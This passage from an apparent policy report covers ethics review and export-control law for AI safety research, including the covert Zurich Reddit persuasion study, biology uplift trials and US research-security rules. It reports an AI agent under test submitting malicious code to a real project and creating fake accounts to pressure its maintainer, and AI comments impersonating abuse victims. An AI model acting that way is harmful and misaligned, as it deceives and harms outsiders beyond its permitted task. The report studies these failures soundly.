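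Universities have since written their own guidance. In September 2025, Northeastern University's *New Form* (2025) introduced a pilot form that researchers submit with their application, including for exempt studies. Researchers use it to explain how they will handle problems such as bias and invented answers, and how they will tell participants about the AI. The form applies both when a chatbot is part of an experiment and when software only transcribes an interview. Northeastern says the form is meant to collect the right information at the start, not to set a new standard of review. That seems reasonable for a chatbot experiment, where a missing detail can delay a study by weeks, but less so for transcription, which many researchers now treat as routine.

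UCI's April 2026 guidance treats an AI tool as an outside supplier. It red-flags AI that makes decisions affecting subjects and AI that translates consent forms or other material participants will read. A qualified human translator must verify any AI translation of a consent form. UCI also suggests asking where a system's training data came from and whether there is evidence that it does what its makers promise. At Teachers College, if the IT office has not already approved a technology, researchers must take it to that office before the ethics board will approve the study.

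All three universities mostly treat AI as something a researcher uses on or for participants. None of Northeastern's four examples involves asking people to make a model misbehave. A red-teaming group may find some of the questions oddly phrased, because its study is supposed to supply the evidence of reliability they call for. The group will probably do better to attach a page explaining that the research studies the model's failures and describing what participants will see when the model fails.

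### What conferences ask authors to state

Unlike ethics boards, which see a project before it begins, conferences see it when it is finished. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS requires authors to submit a checklist with their paper, answering each question "yes", "no" or "not applicable" with a short justification. Authors who used crowd workers or human subjects state whether the paper includes the full instructions and details of payment. A separate question covers the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed them, and whether an ethics board or its local equivalent approved the work. Under the conference's ethics code, participants should be paid at least the local minimum wage.

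The checklist requires approval only where the authors' country or institution does, so a group whose board decided that labellers were not subjects can explain that decision and still publish. But the questions about payment and instructions also apply to labelling, so the conference sometimes examines labellers' treatment more closely than the ethics board did. ACL, the main association for language-technology research, uses a similar checklist that also covers consent and the labellers' demographics.

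Conference checks on ethics approval come too late to protect the study's participants, although reviewers can refer a paper for ethics review. The checks are probably more useful as a warning, because a doctoral student who knows that a conference will ask about approval has a reason to contact the review board before paying the first crowd worker.

### British and European differences

Britain has no general equivalent of the Common Rule for research outside medicine. Universities require ethics approval under their own policies, and research funders expect them to. Studies that recruit patients through the National Health Service go to a separate system of committees. Many British universities approve low-risk projects using a departmental checklist, much like an American exemption. Universities set their own criteria, so two universities working on the same labelling study can reach different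 decisions.

In much of continental Europe, too, the laws that require ethics approval mainly cover medical research. For other studies, the university or the funder often requires it. Applicants for grants from Horizon Europe, the European Union's main research programme, complete an ethics self-assessment with questions about human participants, personal data and AI. The European Commission can make further safeguards a condition of the grant.

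The larger difference is data protection law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and its British counterpart apply to information about any identifiable living person, whether or not it is private and whoever funds the research. Research on a public collection of chatbot conversations that still contains names may be exempt from the Common Rule, but a European group needs a legal basis for using the collection. The group may also have to assess the privacy risks in writing and tell the people concerned, unless telling them would take disproportionate effort. The law still applies if the group replaces names with codes that it can reverse.

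Consent also works differently in Britain and the United States. Universities in both countries normally ask participants to agree to take part, but a British university often relies on its public task of doing research, rather than on that consent, as its legal basis for handling their data. An American group that reuses its usual consent form for a European study may therefore leave out information that participants are entitled to. UCI warns its researchers that the GDPR may apply when subjects are in Europe or Britain, and that China's privacy law may apply when they are in China, so an online labelling study run from California can come under several laws at once.

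## Ethics review in four safety studies, and the risks it leaves out

Ethics boards judge a study mainly by what it could do to the people taking part. Bystanders caught up in an experiment have less protection, and so do people who might later be harmed by someone using its results. Four recent studies show these gaps. One tested whether AI could change opinions on a public forum, and the other three tested whether AI helps novices with biology.

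### A covert experiment on Reddit

Reddit is a site of discussion forums whose volunteer moderators set the rules. On r/ChangeMyView, which has almost four million members, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes their mind, they award its author a "delta". Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI to argue with members under invented human identities. They did not tell the members, the moderators or Reddit, although the forum bans undisclosed AI content.

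The anonymous researchers describe the design in a draft paper, *Can AI Change Your View?* They randomly assigned each post to one of three treatment arms:

- **Generic:** the models saw only the post.
- **Personalised:** the models also received the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political views, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments.
- **Community style:** a model that the researchers had fine-tuned on past delta-winning comments wrote the reply.

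The AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They replied to 1,061 posts, and the researchers analysed 478 of these after discarding posts that users had deleted. Personalised comments won a delta 18% of the time, generic ones 17% and community-style ones 9%, compared with 3% for human comments. The gap between personalised and generic comments is well within the margin of error, so profiling members' ethnicity and politics, which invaded their privacy more than any other part of the design, produced no measurable gain.

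In April 2024, the ethics committee of the University of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences reviewed the plan for the Reddit study, one of four in a project that The Washington Post (2025) describes as an investigation of whether AI could reduce political polarisation. The committee considered the Reddit study "exceptionally challenging". According to the university's statement in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. But its assessments are recommendations that are "not legally binding". The researchers broke the forum's rules and still wrote in their draft that the committee had approved the study.

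The forum's moderators report that, after the review, the researchers switched from the "values based arguments" the committee had authorised to personalised and fine-tuned ones without consulting it again (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). An American board would have had to approve that change first, unless the study was exempt. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the lead researcher left the university in September 2024, before starting the experiment. The university argues that the researchers are therefore responsible. In the United States, a researcher who moves normally needs the new institution to approve the study or assume oversight of it.

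A researcher read every comment before it was posted, but this check did not stop comments in which the AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The prompt for guessing members' personal details also falsely stated that the members had given informed consent, and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy.

The researchers' main defence was that the study could not work if people knew about it. Participants in laboratory experiments know they are being watched, unlike the targets of a real propagandist, who get no warning. In The Atlantic's *‘The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen’* (2025), the researchers argue that "an unaware setting was necessary" and that none of the comments advocated harmful positions. They also pointed out that members of this forum ask for arguments against their views. The researchers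 had at least applied for ethics review, and many others who use Reddit data may not. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 analysis in which only 13.9% of Reddit studies mentioned an ethics board or something similar. The university partly sided with the researchers and told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate.

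Critics thought the researchers had underestimated the harm. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, rejected the idea that deceiving people without their consent was low-risk. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University worried that forum members might stop taking part if they couldn't tell whether they were arguing with a person. Retraction Watch reported both comments in *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. The moderators said OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's posts, without experimenting on any members. Christian Tarsney, a researcher at the University of Texas at Austin, told The Atlantic that laboratory experiments had already found AI more persuasive than most people.

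Later work weakens the claim that researchers cannot study covert persuasion with consent. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants agreed at the start that they might encounter persuasive information. Yale and Columbia both deemed the study exempt, and the researchers built a system that alerted them immediately to sensitive or unsafe exchanges. The Zurich team could reply that people who have consented are more guarded. The later study's weak effect doesn't clearly support that reply, because the study measured political views over eight weeks, while a delta records only that somebody found an argument convincing that day.

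The Zurich committee's chair told the moderators that the principal investigator had received a formal warning, which is hard to reconcile with the university's claim that the study was no longer its responsibility. Reddit banned the accounts and announced "formal legal demands", and Zurich's data protection commissioner expressed concern about the profiling. One of the researchers reported dozens of death threats. The committee had told the moderators that it had no legal power to prevent publication, but the team apologised and decided not to publish.

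The committee has promised stricter review and says it will coordinate with online communities before future experiments, but neither reform gives it the power to stop a study. In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, says she would have asked whether the risk was no greater than in daily life, whether any other method could answer the question, and whether the knowledge justified going without consent. She would also have required the moderators' permission and a debriefing that let participants withdraw their data.

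The moderators have said they would have refused, so a committee that could enforce Hurst's conditions would have prevented the experiment. But Hurst admits she might not have foreseen an AI posing as a trauma therapist or an abuse victim. A committee could reduce that risk by asking for sample replies from a trial run or requiring a list of identities the model must not adopt.

Researchers still experiment on Reddit users without asking them. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) used accounts that only gave awards to users, which is far milder than arguing with them about politics or abuse. The researchers decided not to debrief users by private message because users were unlikely to remember the interaction. They plan instead to announce the experiment in a public post when the study is published. Many of these users will probably never see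 it, so it falls short of the debriefing Hurst describes.

### Three studies of AI and novice biologists

Safety researchers worry that AI could help untrained people make biological weapons. Three recent uplift studies compared novices who could use AI with novices who had only the internet. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial by Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a pilot at the US government's Los Alamos National Laboratory. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) comes from the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, with co-authors at Oxford and Berkeley.

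| | Active Site | Los Alamos | Scale AI and SecureBio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 novices | 10 employees | 57 novices |
| Work | 39 four-hour laboratory sessions in eight weeks | One three-day laboratory task, with two attempts | Problems on a screen, lasting up to 13 hours |
| Success with AI | 5.2% completed the core tasks | 4 of 5 people | Just over 17% accuracy |
| Success with the internet only | 6.6% | 3 of 5 people | About 5% accuracy |
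| Ethics board named | Advarra, a commercial board | The laboratory's own board | None |

In the **Active Site** trial, participants worked without guidance on tasks that together resemble the steps of making a virus, using harmless materials. Those in the AI group could use models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. Few people in either group completed the core tasks. Hong and colleagues had planned for far higher completion rates, about 40% with AI and 19% without, so the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have made success somewhat less likely or more than twice as likely.

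Private organisations paid for the trial, so the Common Rule probably did not require a review. Active Site still submitted the protocol to Advarra, which approved it and all later amendments. The researchers changed the protocol on the trial's second day, when too few people were passing the first task. A board that takes a month to review each amendment could hold up half of an eight-week trial.

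The published safeguards mostly concern the participants, who completed safety training and gave written consent. The recruitment material told them they would still be paid for the time they had spent if they withdrew. Two other bodies considered different risks. One was a biosafety committee, which normally checks that biological materials are handled safely. The other was an advisory board of specialists in biosecurity, virology and national security, which considered the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication.

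The Los Alamos laboratory's own ethics board approved the pilot before anyone enrolled. All ten participants worked for the laboratory, a familiar concern for ethics boards because employees may find it hard to refuse their employer. The participants gave written consent, and staff watched them throughout. When a participant got stuck, an expert helped them continue, so the results reflect human help as well as AI. Romero-Severson and colleagues consider the pilot too small to give a statistically reliable answer.

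They also describe a conflict between safety and realism. A useful uplift test should be so hard that hardly anyone succeeds without AI, and it should resemble something a malicious person might do. But novices make mistakes, so the materials must be safe even when a step goes wrong. They put safety first and suggest making a harmless task harder by limiting the time or leaving out some materials.

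They add that formal review "may not be required for research that is not federally funded", but recommend it anyway because it makes this kind of research more legitimate. Their own pilot needed formal review because Los Alamos belongs to the US Department of Energy, which follows the Common Rule.

**Scale AI and SecureBio.** This study reported the most worrying result. The odds of a correct answer were 4.16 times as high with AI, and novices with AI did better than experts on three of the four tests that had expert results. Zhang and colleagues also conclude that the models' safeguards did little to stop people, because the notes of 89.6% of participants with AI gave no indication of difficulty getting past them. Some participants may have met a refusal and not mentioned it.

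In the paper's section on ethics and confidentiality, the researchers report that they told participants to keep personal information out of their notes and had them agree not to share the test questions. They name no ethics board and give no approval number or exemption. A board may still have reviewed the study, since authors sometimes leave this out. The study had co-authors at Oxford and Berkeley, but that doesn't show that either university had to review it, because a university's duty to review usually depends on what its own people did in the study. Most of the people who did the written tasks were hourly staff, so an ethics board would probably have asked the same question about pressure from an employer as at Los Alamos.

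Zhang and colleagues defend publishing by arguing that hiding the result would leave governments and biosecurity specialists unaware of a fast-changing risk, and that they left out any detail that could help somebody cause harm. Both arguments are reasonable, but the paper names no independent group that checked them. The two laboratory studies, which used harmless materials and found small or uncertain effects, report more outside review than the study with the strongest evidence of danger.

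### What American boards are told to leave out

Even if an American ethics board had reviewed all four studies, it would have had limited power to consider how somebody might misuse the findings. Under section 46.111(a)(2) of the Common Rule, a board must find that the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to the expected benefits and the importance of the knowledge. Under the same paragraph, boards should not treat "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" as risks within their responsibility.

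The rule gives effects on public policy as an example of what it excludes. A board that could weigh such effects might block a study of policing or welfare because its members disliked the likely conclusion. Many researchers would therefore defend the exclusion as a protection for academic freedom. Ethics boards also have little expertise in predicting how other people will use a result.

The exclusion removes one of the main risks of AI safety research from ethics review. Suppose an uplift study finds that one model helps novices past a step where they usually fail. A board can ask whether participants might hurt themselves in the laboratory and whether anyone could identify them from their chat records. It should not reject the study because a reader might choose that model for an attack. Yet it may count the value of the knowledge as a reason to approve the study, the imbalance that SACHRP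 criticised.

Many studies never reach this test, because boards do not weigh the risks and benefits of exempt research in the same way. For *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), researchers had an AI argue for conspiracy theories, and MIT's ethics committee deemed all four experiments exempt. Participants gave consent and knew they were talking to an AI, and everyone who heard the case for a conspiracy theory went through a corrective debriefing before leaving. These precautions protect the participants well, but they do not protect people whom a propagandist might later target with the same method.

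Red teaming usually gets no ethics review. If a group finds a reliable way to make an open-weight model give dangerous instructions, the researchers, and perhaps a conference's reviewers, decide how much to reveal.

Bystanders are hard to protect because they often don't meet the Common Rule's definition of a human subject. In the Zurich experiment, the members whose posts the AI answered would clearly have met it, but thousands of others may only have read the comments. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), an analysis of the comments the AI accounts left, suggests that rules built around individual consent can miss harm to a whole community. It proposes consulting communities beforehand and forbidding AI to impersonate people in forums meant for debate.

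### When a test reaches a real person

An AI agent can harm a bystander even when nobody planned an experiment on people. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 internet access and switched off its cyber safeguards for a cybersecurity test. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer, the person who decides which changes to accept. The institute reports that no harm resulted.

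The study later replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. This did not reduce the rate of attacks, so telling an agent that outsiders are real is not enough to protect them. When asked separately, though, the model often recognised that attacking would be harmful.

A university ethics board would probably not have caught the problem. The test was about a model, and its designers did not set out to gather information about any person. A researcher filling in an American university's ethics form could have truthfully written that there were no participants, and many researchers would not have filled one in. The fake accounts did communicate with a real maintainer, but by the time anyone knew that, it was too late for prior review.

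An earlier case supports this. In 2020, Wu and Lu at the University of Minnesota sent deliberately flawed changes to the volunteers who maintain Linux, a widely used operating system, to see whether they would notice. In their paper on these "hypocrite commits" (2021), they reported that the university's ethics board had determined that the work was not human research. The maintainers disagreed. One of them moved to block contributions from the university in April 2021, and Wu and Lu withdrew the paper. The British institute's test would have given a board even less reason to step in, because the institute had not meant to involve a maintainer at all, let alone deceive one.

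The institute does review studies with participants. Its Research Assurance Board and an Oxford University committee approved *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), in which people talked to either a human or an AI without knowing which. Participants gave informed consent, but a stranger whom an agent finds on the internet has no chance to.

A technical reviewer would have had a better chance of preventing the incident, by asking what the agent could reach and who would notice if it left the test. At universities, the information-security office comes closest to this role, but it mostly reviews where the university's data go and may not consider what an agent could do to other people's systems. A university could require researchers to run agents on a closed network, or to have a person approve every message and code submission before it leaves the network. Both measures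 would make some tests less realistic, and approving every action could be impractical when an agent takes thousands.

### Who could review the wider risks

Stanford University has tried to fill the gap with a separate Ethics and Society Review, which Bernstein, Levi and colleagues describe in *Ethics and society review* (2021). Applicants to a participating grant programme write a statement of the risks their project poses to society, to particular groups and to the wider world, and explain how they will reduce those risks. A panel of faculty from several disciplines reads the statement and may discuss changes with the applicants. The programme releases the money only after the review is complete.

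The first-year evaluation covered a large AI grant programme at the university. All the researchers who responded were willing to go through the process again, and 58% felt it had influenced their project's design. The sample was small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The panel often raised concerns about harm to minorities and about dual use, the risk that someone could use the research to do harm.

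These results are encouraging for a new layer of review, since researchers usually resent extra forms. But they measure researchers' opinions of the process, not whether it prevented harm. The review also takes place before the research begins, when an applicant may not know what an agent will do or how alarming an uplift result will be.

Stanford's panel can hold back a project's funding, which gives it leverage that Zurich's committee lacked, since researchers can ignore advice. This leverage doesn't extend to work paid for from other sources, and it would have had little hold over a researcher who left the university before starting the study. A foundation that funds safety research could attach the same condition to its own grants and so reach groups outside universities.

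Biosafety committees are better established. American institutions that receive NIH money for recombinant DNA research must have one, and it must include members from outside the institution. These committees know how to judge whether a laboratory can contain its materials and whether novices can use them safely, as in the Active Site trial. But they have nothing to inspect in a study done entirely on computers, even if its findings are more useful to an attacker.

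A publication advisory board can review the results, which neither of the other two normally sees. It can ask the researchers to remove a detail, report only averages or show the full findings to a government before releasing them. Its members can also be specialists in the relevant danger, whom a general ethics board rarely has. For a study like Scale AI and SecureBio's, such a board seems the most useful addition, because most of the risk to outsiders comes from what the paper reveals.

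However, two of Active Site's funders, Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity work, and the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, each had a representative on its advisory board. The forum's members include the companies whose models the trial tested, which benefit from a finding that their models gave little help. Hong and colleagues report that the funders had no authority over the trial's design. The researchers also registered their main outcome before the trial and their statistical plan before they knew which participants had used AI, which makes it harder to change the conclusion to please a sponsor. Still, the board's independence would have been easier to defend if no funder had been represented on it.

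Every extra review takes time, and uplift results quickly become outdated. Active Site's trial ended in August 2025, and its paper appeared in February 2026, after the companies had released newer models. It would make sense for a publication board to review only studies that measure dangerous abilities or release new attack methods, not routine work on whether a chatbot gives biased answers.

A university also has to be careful about what powers it gives such a board. Researchers keep control of their paper if they are free to reject the board's advice. But if an outside funder can forbid publication, the project may lose its exemption from export controls.

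## The export-control exemption for published research

A company's veto over publication can bring a project under export-control law, which covers information as well as goods. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs the Export Administration Regulations, the main American rules for technology with both civilian and military uses. Most university research is exempt from them because the researchers intend to publish it.

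### A foreign student in an American laboratory

A deemed export is the release of controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States. Suppose a US university group wants to test whether the owner of an advanced AI chip could disable its security features, and the manufacturer sends the group unpublished design documents. If a Chinese doctoral student reads them, the law may treat that as an export to China, even though the documents never leave the United States.

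Under BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations*, discussing technology with someone or showing them an item that reveals it counts as a release. A release to a foreign person is treated as an export to their most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence, so a student who was born in China and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. Permanent residents of the United States and refugees do not count as foreign persons.

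Whether a student needs a licence depends on the technology and the student's country. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports*, a guide for its researchers, explains that most university research involves no deemed exports and that a person's nationality alone does not create one.

Mistakes can be serious, though. In 2009, a federal court sentenced John Reece Roth, a retired University of Tennessee professor, to four years in prison for offences that included giving a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student access to data from an Air Force drone project. The case gives export-control offices good reason to be cautious, although it came under the stricter rules for military technology and testing a chatbot is unlikely to lead to anything similar.

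### What the exclusion requires

The fundamental research exclusion (15 CFR 734.8) exempts the results of open research from these rules. The research must be in science, engineering or mathematics, and of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share widely. The researchers must intend to publish the results and must not have accepted restrictions "for proprietary or national security reasons".

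Research can qualify regardless of who funds it, even if it is done in a company's laboratory. BIS presumes that research at accredited American universities is fundamental unless the facts show otherwise, according to its *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016), a set of answers to common questions. If the exclusion applies, the Chinese student can work on the results without a licence, and the group can send a draft to a foreign co-author.

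The policy behind the exclusion dates from the Cold War, when Soviet-bloc intelligence services were seeking American technology. A small but significant part of their effort targeted research at universities and federal laboratories, but a 1982 National Academy of Sciences study found that universities and open scientific communication contributed little to the loss of technology. The White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called NSDD-189, therefore kept the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control, the government was to classify the work.

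NSDD-189 protects less than many academics assume. It covers only federally funded research, and it permits other restrictions that a statute provides for. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, warned at the time that academics had welcomed a directive with a loophole. A president can also replace the directive, and BIS can amend section 734.8.

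### How an agreement with a company can end it

Suppose a company offers a university group early access to an unreleased model, on condition that everything about the model stays confidential. The group could lose the exclusion as follows:

1. The researchers sign. Their results describe the model, so the agreement covers the results as well as anything the company tells them.
2. They are no longer free to publish, so any technology or source code in the results becomes subject to the regulations.
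3. The export-control office has to classify that material and check the nationality of everyone who will see it.
4. If a member of the group needs a licence, that person has to stay away from the material until BIS grants one.
5. When the confidentiality ends, perhaps on the day the company releases the model, the results qualify for the exclusion again.

Most red-teaming projects would never reach the fourth step. In export law, "technology" means roughly the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and a table of refusal rates hardly fits that description. Usually the project is just delayed while the office establishes this. A narrower agreement would avoid the problem by protecting only the documents the company supplies and leaving the researchers free to publish what they find.

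**A right to block publication.** Companies that sponsor research often ask to see a paper before it is published. The regulations allow a sponsor to check that the paper doesn't accidentally reveal confidential information it gave the researchers, and to delay publication briefly to protect a patent. But if the sponsor can decide to keep the new results as trade secrets, BIS no longer considers the research fundamental, even if the sponsor would need the researchers' cooperation.

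With AI models, this distinction depends on how the contract defines confidential information. If the definition includes "the behaviour of the model", the company can use its review for confidential information to veto the whole paper, because the group studied the model's behaviour. A university lawyer can prevent this by limiting the definition to material the company has marked as confidential.

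**Controlled technology as an input.** The exclusion covers the results of the research, but a note in section 734.8 excludes controlled technology that somebody releases to the researchers for their work. In the chip example, the group's findings may be free of export controls while the manufacturer's documents are not. BIS advises a company in the manufacturer's position to classify its information and discuss with the university which foreign nationals will have access to it. If their agreement lets the university publish the information, the regulations don't apply to sharing it.

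The exclusion covers results that will be published, since there is little point in keeping a student away from something anyone will soon be able to read. It doesn't cover a manufacturer's confidential documents, which stay secret after the paper appears. If it did, a company could avoid export controls by passing its designs through a university laboratory. The exclusion doesn't cover physical goods either, because publishing a paper about a virus doesn't give readers a sample.

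Using a controlled tool is usually less of a problem than learning how it works. According to BIS's *Deemed exports and fundamental research involving chemical and biological items*, someone who only operates controlled laboratory equipment does not normally need a licence, because information counts as "use" technology only if it covers all six of a set of activities that runs from operating and installing the equipment to overhauling and refurbishing it. By the same reasoning, a student who sends prompts to a model through the company's website probably receives no controlled technology, but one who reads its training code might.

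| Term in the agreement | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|
| The company checks the paper for confidential information it supplied | The results still qualify |
| The company may briefly delay the paper to protect a patent | The results still qualify |
| The company may keep new findings as trade secrets | The research does not qualify |
| The company may forbid publication for any reason | The results do not qualify until that right ends |
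| The researchers may not publish the company's own documents | The results can qualify, but the documents do not |
| The US government limits which nationalities may take part | The results can qualify if the researchers comply and remain free to publish |

### Why many universities refuse such terms

Many universities reject publication vetoes and nationality limits without asking whether a particular project would need a licence, partly for practical reasons. More than half of American doctorates in computer science go to people on temporary visas, so a project that excluded foreign nationals could exclude most of a professor's students. The university would also have to control who enters a room, opens a folder or attends a group meeting. Students also have reason to object to publication vetoes, since they need publications to graduate and find jobs.

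Some policies are stricter than the regulation. Guidance from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), which the University of California manages for the Energy Department, applies the exclusion only if a project is "not subject to publication approval by sponsors or the government" and its researchers have accepted no "citizenship-based restrictions" on who may join the team. BIS is more lenient about government limits, as the last row of the table shows. Stanford's policy on openness in research bars programmes that require secrecy, with limited exceptions.

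These policies rule out some of the collaborations that would tell outsiders most about advanced models. A university with such a policy could not normally accept:

- a project to test an unreleased model if the company chooses which findings become public;
- permanent secrecy about the results of inspecting a company's weights or training code;
- a dangerous-capability study that is open only to American citizens.

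A company can take restricted work to a private testing firm or hire a professor as a personal consultant. Some universities also accept it at separate laboratories, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. These options are little help to a doctoral student who needs to publish. A university's refusal can still help the public, because a company that wants the university's expertise may have to give up its veto over publication. A smaller university that needs the money may find it harder to refuse.

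### Findings that researchers want to withhold

Safety researchers sometimes have good reason to withhold a finding, such as a dangerous capability or a weakness that the developer has not yet fixed. Withholding it does not take the whole project out of the exclusion. According to BIS's 2016 answers, when investigators cut material from a paper because of security concerns, only that material becomes subject to the regulations, and the rest still counts as the product of fundamental research.

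Researchers who shared material with a foreign colleague before deciding to withhold it from publication have not broken the law, but they may need a licence to share it with another foreign colleague afterwards. The law is less clear when the foreign colleague made the discovery. That person already knows the result, but discussing new details with the rest of the group could count as a release.

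Suppose a group finds a prompt that makes a model explain how to produce a dangerous virus. The group publishes the success rate and a general description of the attack, but withholds the prompt and the model's answers. The prompt is probably not controlled technology, since it is only a request to a chatbot, but the answers could be if they contain anything new. BIS does not control methods already in the open scientific literature, but unpublished information about developing or producing a controlled agent may need a licence. BIS gives the example of research into new ways of making thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas.

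Publication takes research out of the export-control regulations, so the findings with the strongest case for secrecy are the most likely to come under control if researchers withhold them. On its own, this rule gives researchers a reason to publish dangerous instructions. Few safety researchers would do that just to avoid a licence application, but withholding results can create legal duties. A group can limit the problem by recording what it withheld and when, and by asking the export-control office before giving anyone else access.

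Researchers who find a new jailbreak, tell the developer and choose to publish after 90 days probably keep the exclusion, because they still intend to publish and nobody else can stop them. If they promise not to publish until the developer agrees, they have accepted a restriction. A biosecurity board's power to veto the paper is arguably a restriction too, although the regulation mentions only proprietary and national-security restrictions and a board might describe its reasons as ethical. Research that goes through voluntary US government review is more clearly protected, because the regulation treats it as "intended to be published" when the researchers release it in line with the review.

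Sending details of a model's weakness to a developer in China is an ordinary export, whatever the nationality of the people in the laboratory. The exclusion for published research should cover the message if the group will publish the same details later. Otherwise, somebody has to check whether the details are controlled. The rules on hacking tools contain an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities, but its drafters had conventional software flaws in mind, and it is uncertain how far it covers a model's dangerous answers.

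BIS's 2016 answers predate modern chatbots, and their examples involve anthrax bacteria and high-powered lasers. A university can ask the bureau for an advisory opinion on a hard case. That may be worthwhile for a long project on biological risks, but a reply could arrive too late for research on a weakness that the developer will fix in a month.

### Research security and the pressure on open science

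Export controls depend on what information a foreign person receives, while research-security rules mostly concern who a researcher works with and who pays them. Research-security rules apply even if every result will be public. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* draws a similar distinction, since these policies cover the kind of federally funded research that scientists normally publish. A project can therefore meet every condition of section 734.8 and still break the terms of its grant.

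These rules have tightened quickly. Mayer Brown traces the present approach to a presidential memorandum of January 2021, which the Biden administration kept and implemented. NSF has since restricted awards involving malign foreign talent programmes, through which foreign governments recruit researchers. In July 2026, NSF's *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities* announced a broader ban, planned for fiscal year 2027. It would bar a project's senior researchers from using NSF money to collaborate with organisations on US restricted-party lists. They also could not hold positions with these organisations or receive research support from them while the award lasted, even for unrelated work.

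Peck (2026), in *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*, reports that the Pentagon told 30 universities to review their ties with foreign institutions or risk losing federal funding. Disclosure of foreign money has also become stricter. At the start of 2026, the Department of Education opened a new portal for reporting large foreign gifts and contracts under section 117 of the Higher Education Act, and the State Department now helps review the reports. CBS News' *Universities receive millions in funding from foreign entities* found that some of this money came from organisations on government watch lists.

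Congress is considering further limits. The Protecting American Research and Talent Act, introduced in September 2025, would bar federal funding for fundamental research with listed foreign organisations and with Chinese universities that support their country's defence work. Congress dropped an amendment to the 2026 defence bill that would have required universities to track some Pentagon-funded researchers after they left their jobs.

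The proposed rewrite of the federal grant rules could affect the exclusion more directly. Zhang (2026) reports in *OMB Proposes Broad Restrictions on International Research* that the rewrite would stop researchers from spending award money on collaboration with several groups of countries, including those subject to restrictions related to national security, unless a law or a political appointee allowed it. Cole Donovan of the advocacy group Stand Up for Science thinks the national security group could include American allies, since the previous administration put semiconductor export restrictions on 17 EU countries.

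Stand Up for Science argues that these limits would disqualify grant-funded research from the exclusion. That may overstate the legal danger, because under Section 734.8 government-funded research can still qualify if the researchers obey the access controls and remain free to publish. But a university with a stricter policy, like the one at LBNL, might treat the exclusion as lost anyway. Donovan expects universities to limit their foreign involvement and to seek federal approval only when they must.

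Supporters of tighter rules argue that a published paper is only part of what a foreign partner gains. A visiting scientist also learns techniques, sees failed experiments and hears results months before publication. BIS has long recognised this. It tells professors that they can probably discuss unpublished fundamental research with a visiting Chinese expert, but advises them to assume the visitor "will be debriefed later about anything of potential military value".

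In February 2026, two congressional committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who, according to a House investigation, had also held a position at a Chinese research centre on the US Entity List. About 58 of the professor's joint publications acknowledged Energy Department support, and 31 of those were with that centre. NSF concluded in its July announcement that measures to reduce the risk of working with such organisations were not enough.

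Universities accept that some partnerships are dangerous but object to broad bans. In its comments on the grant rules, AAU, an association of leading research universities, said the limits on collaboration were poorly defined and duplicated existing research-security rules. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, recommended requiring researchers to disclose foreign ties rather than banning collaboration. Universities can also cite the 1982 finding that open research contributed little to Soviet gains, but that evidence is decades old, and the Soviet Union never had thousands of doctoral students in American laboratories, as China does.

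The number of joint papers measures how much contact there was, but is little evidence of whether China gained anything it could not have read in a journal. AI safety also differs from the Cold War case because Chinese developers make the strongest open-weight models. American researchers who study those models could learn a lot from the people who trained them, and a ban on collaboration would cut off that knowledge too. Disclosure and careful checks on particular partners seem to suit this work better than a ban on whole countries, although they would miss a researcher who lied.

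The public submitted about 497,000 comments on the proposed grant rules, according to Stand Up for Science Foundation's *The Year-End Pile-Up*. If Congress lets its temporary block lapse on 11 December, the White House could publish a final rule once it finishes its review, but the rule generally could not take effect for at least 30 days.

### The British system

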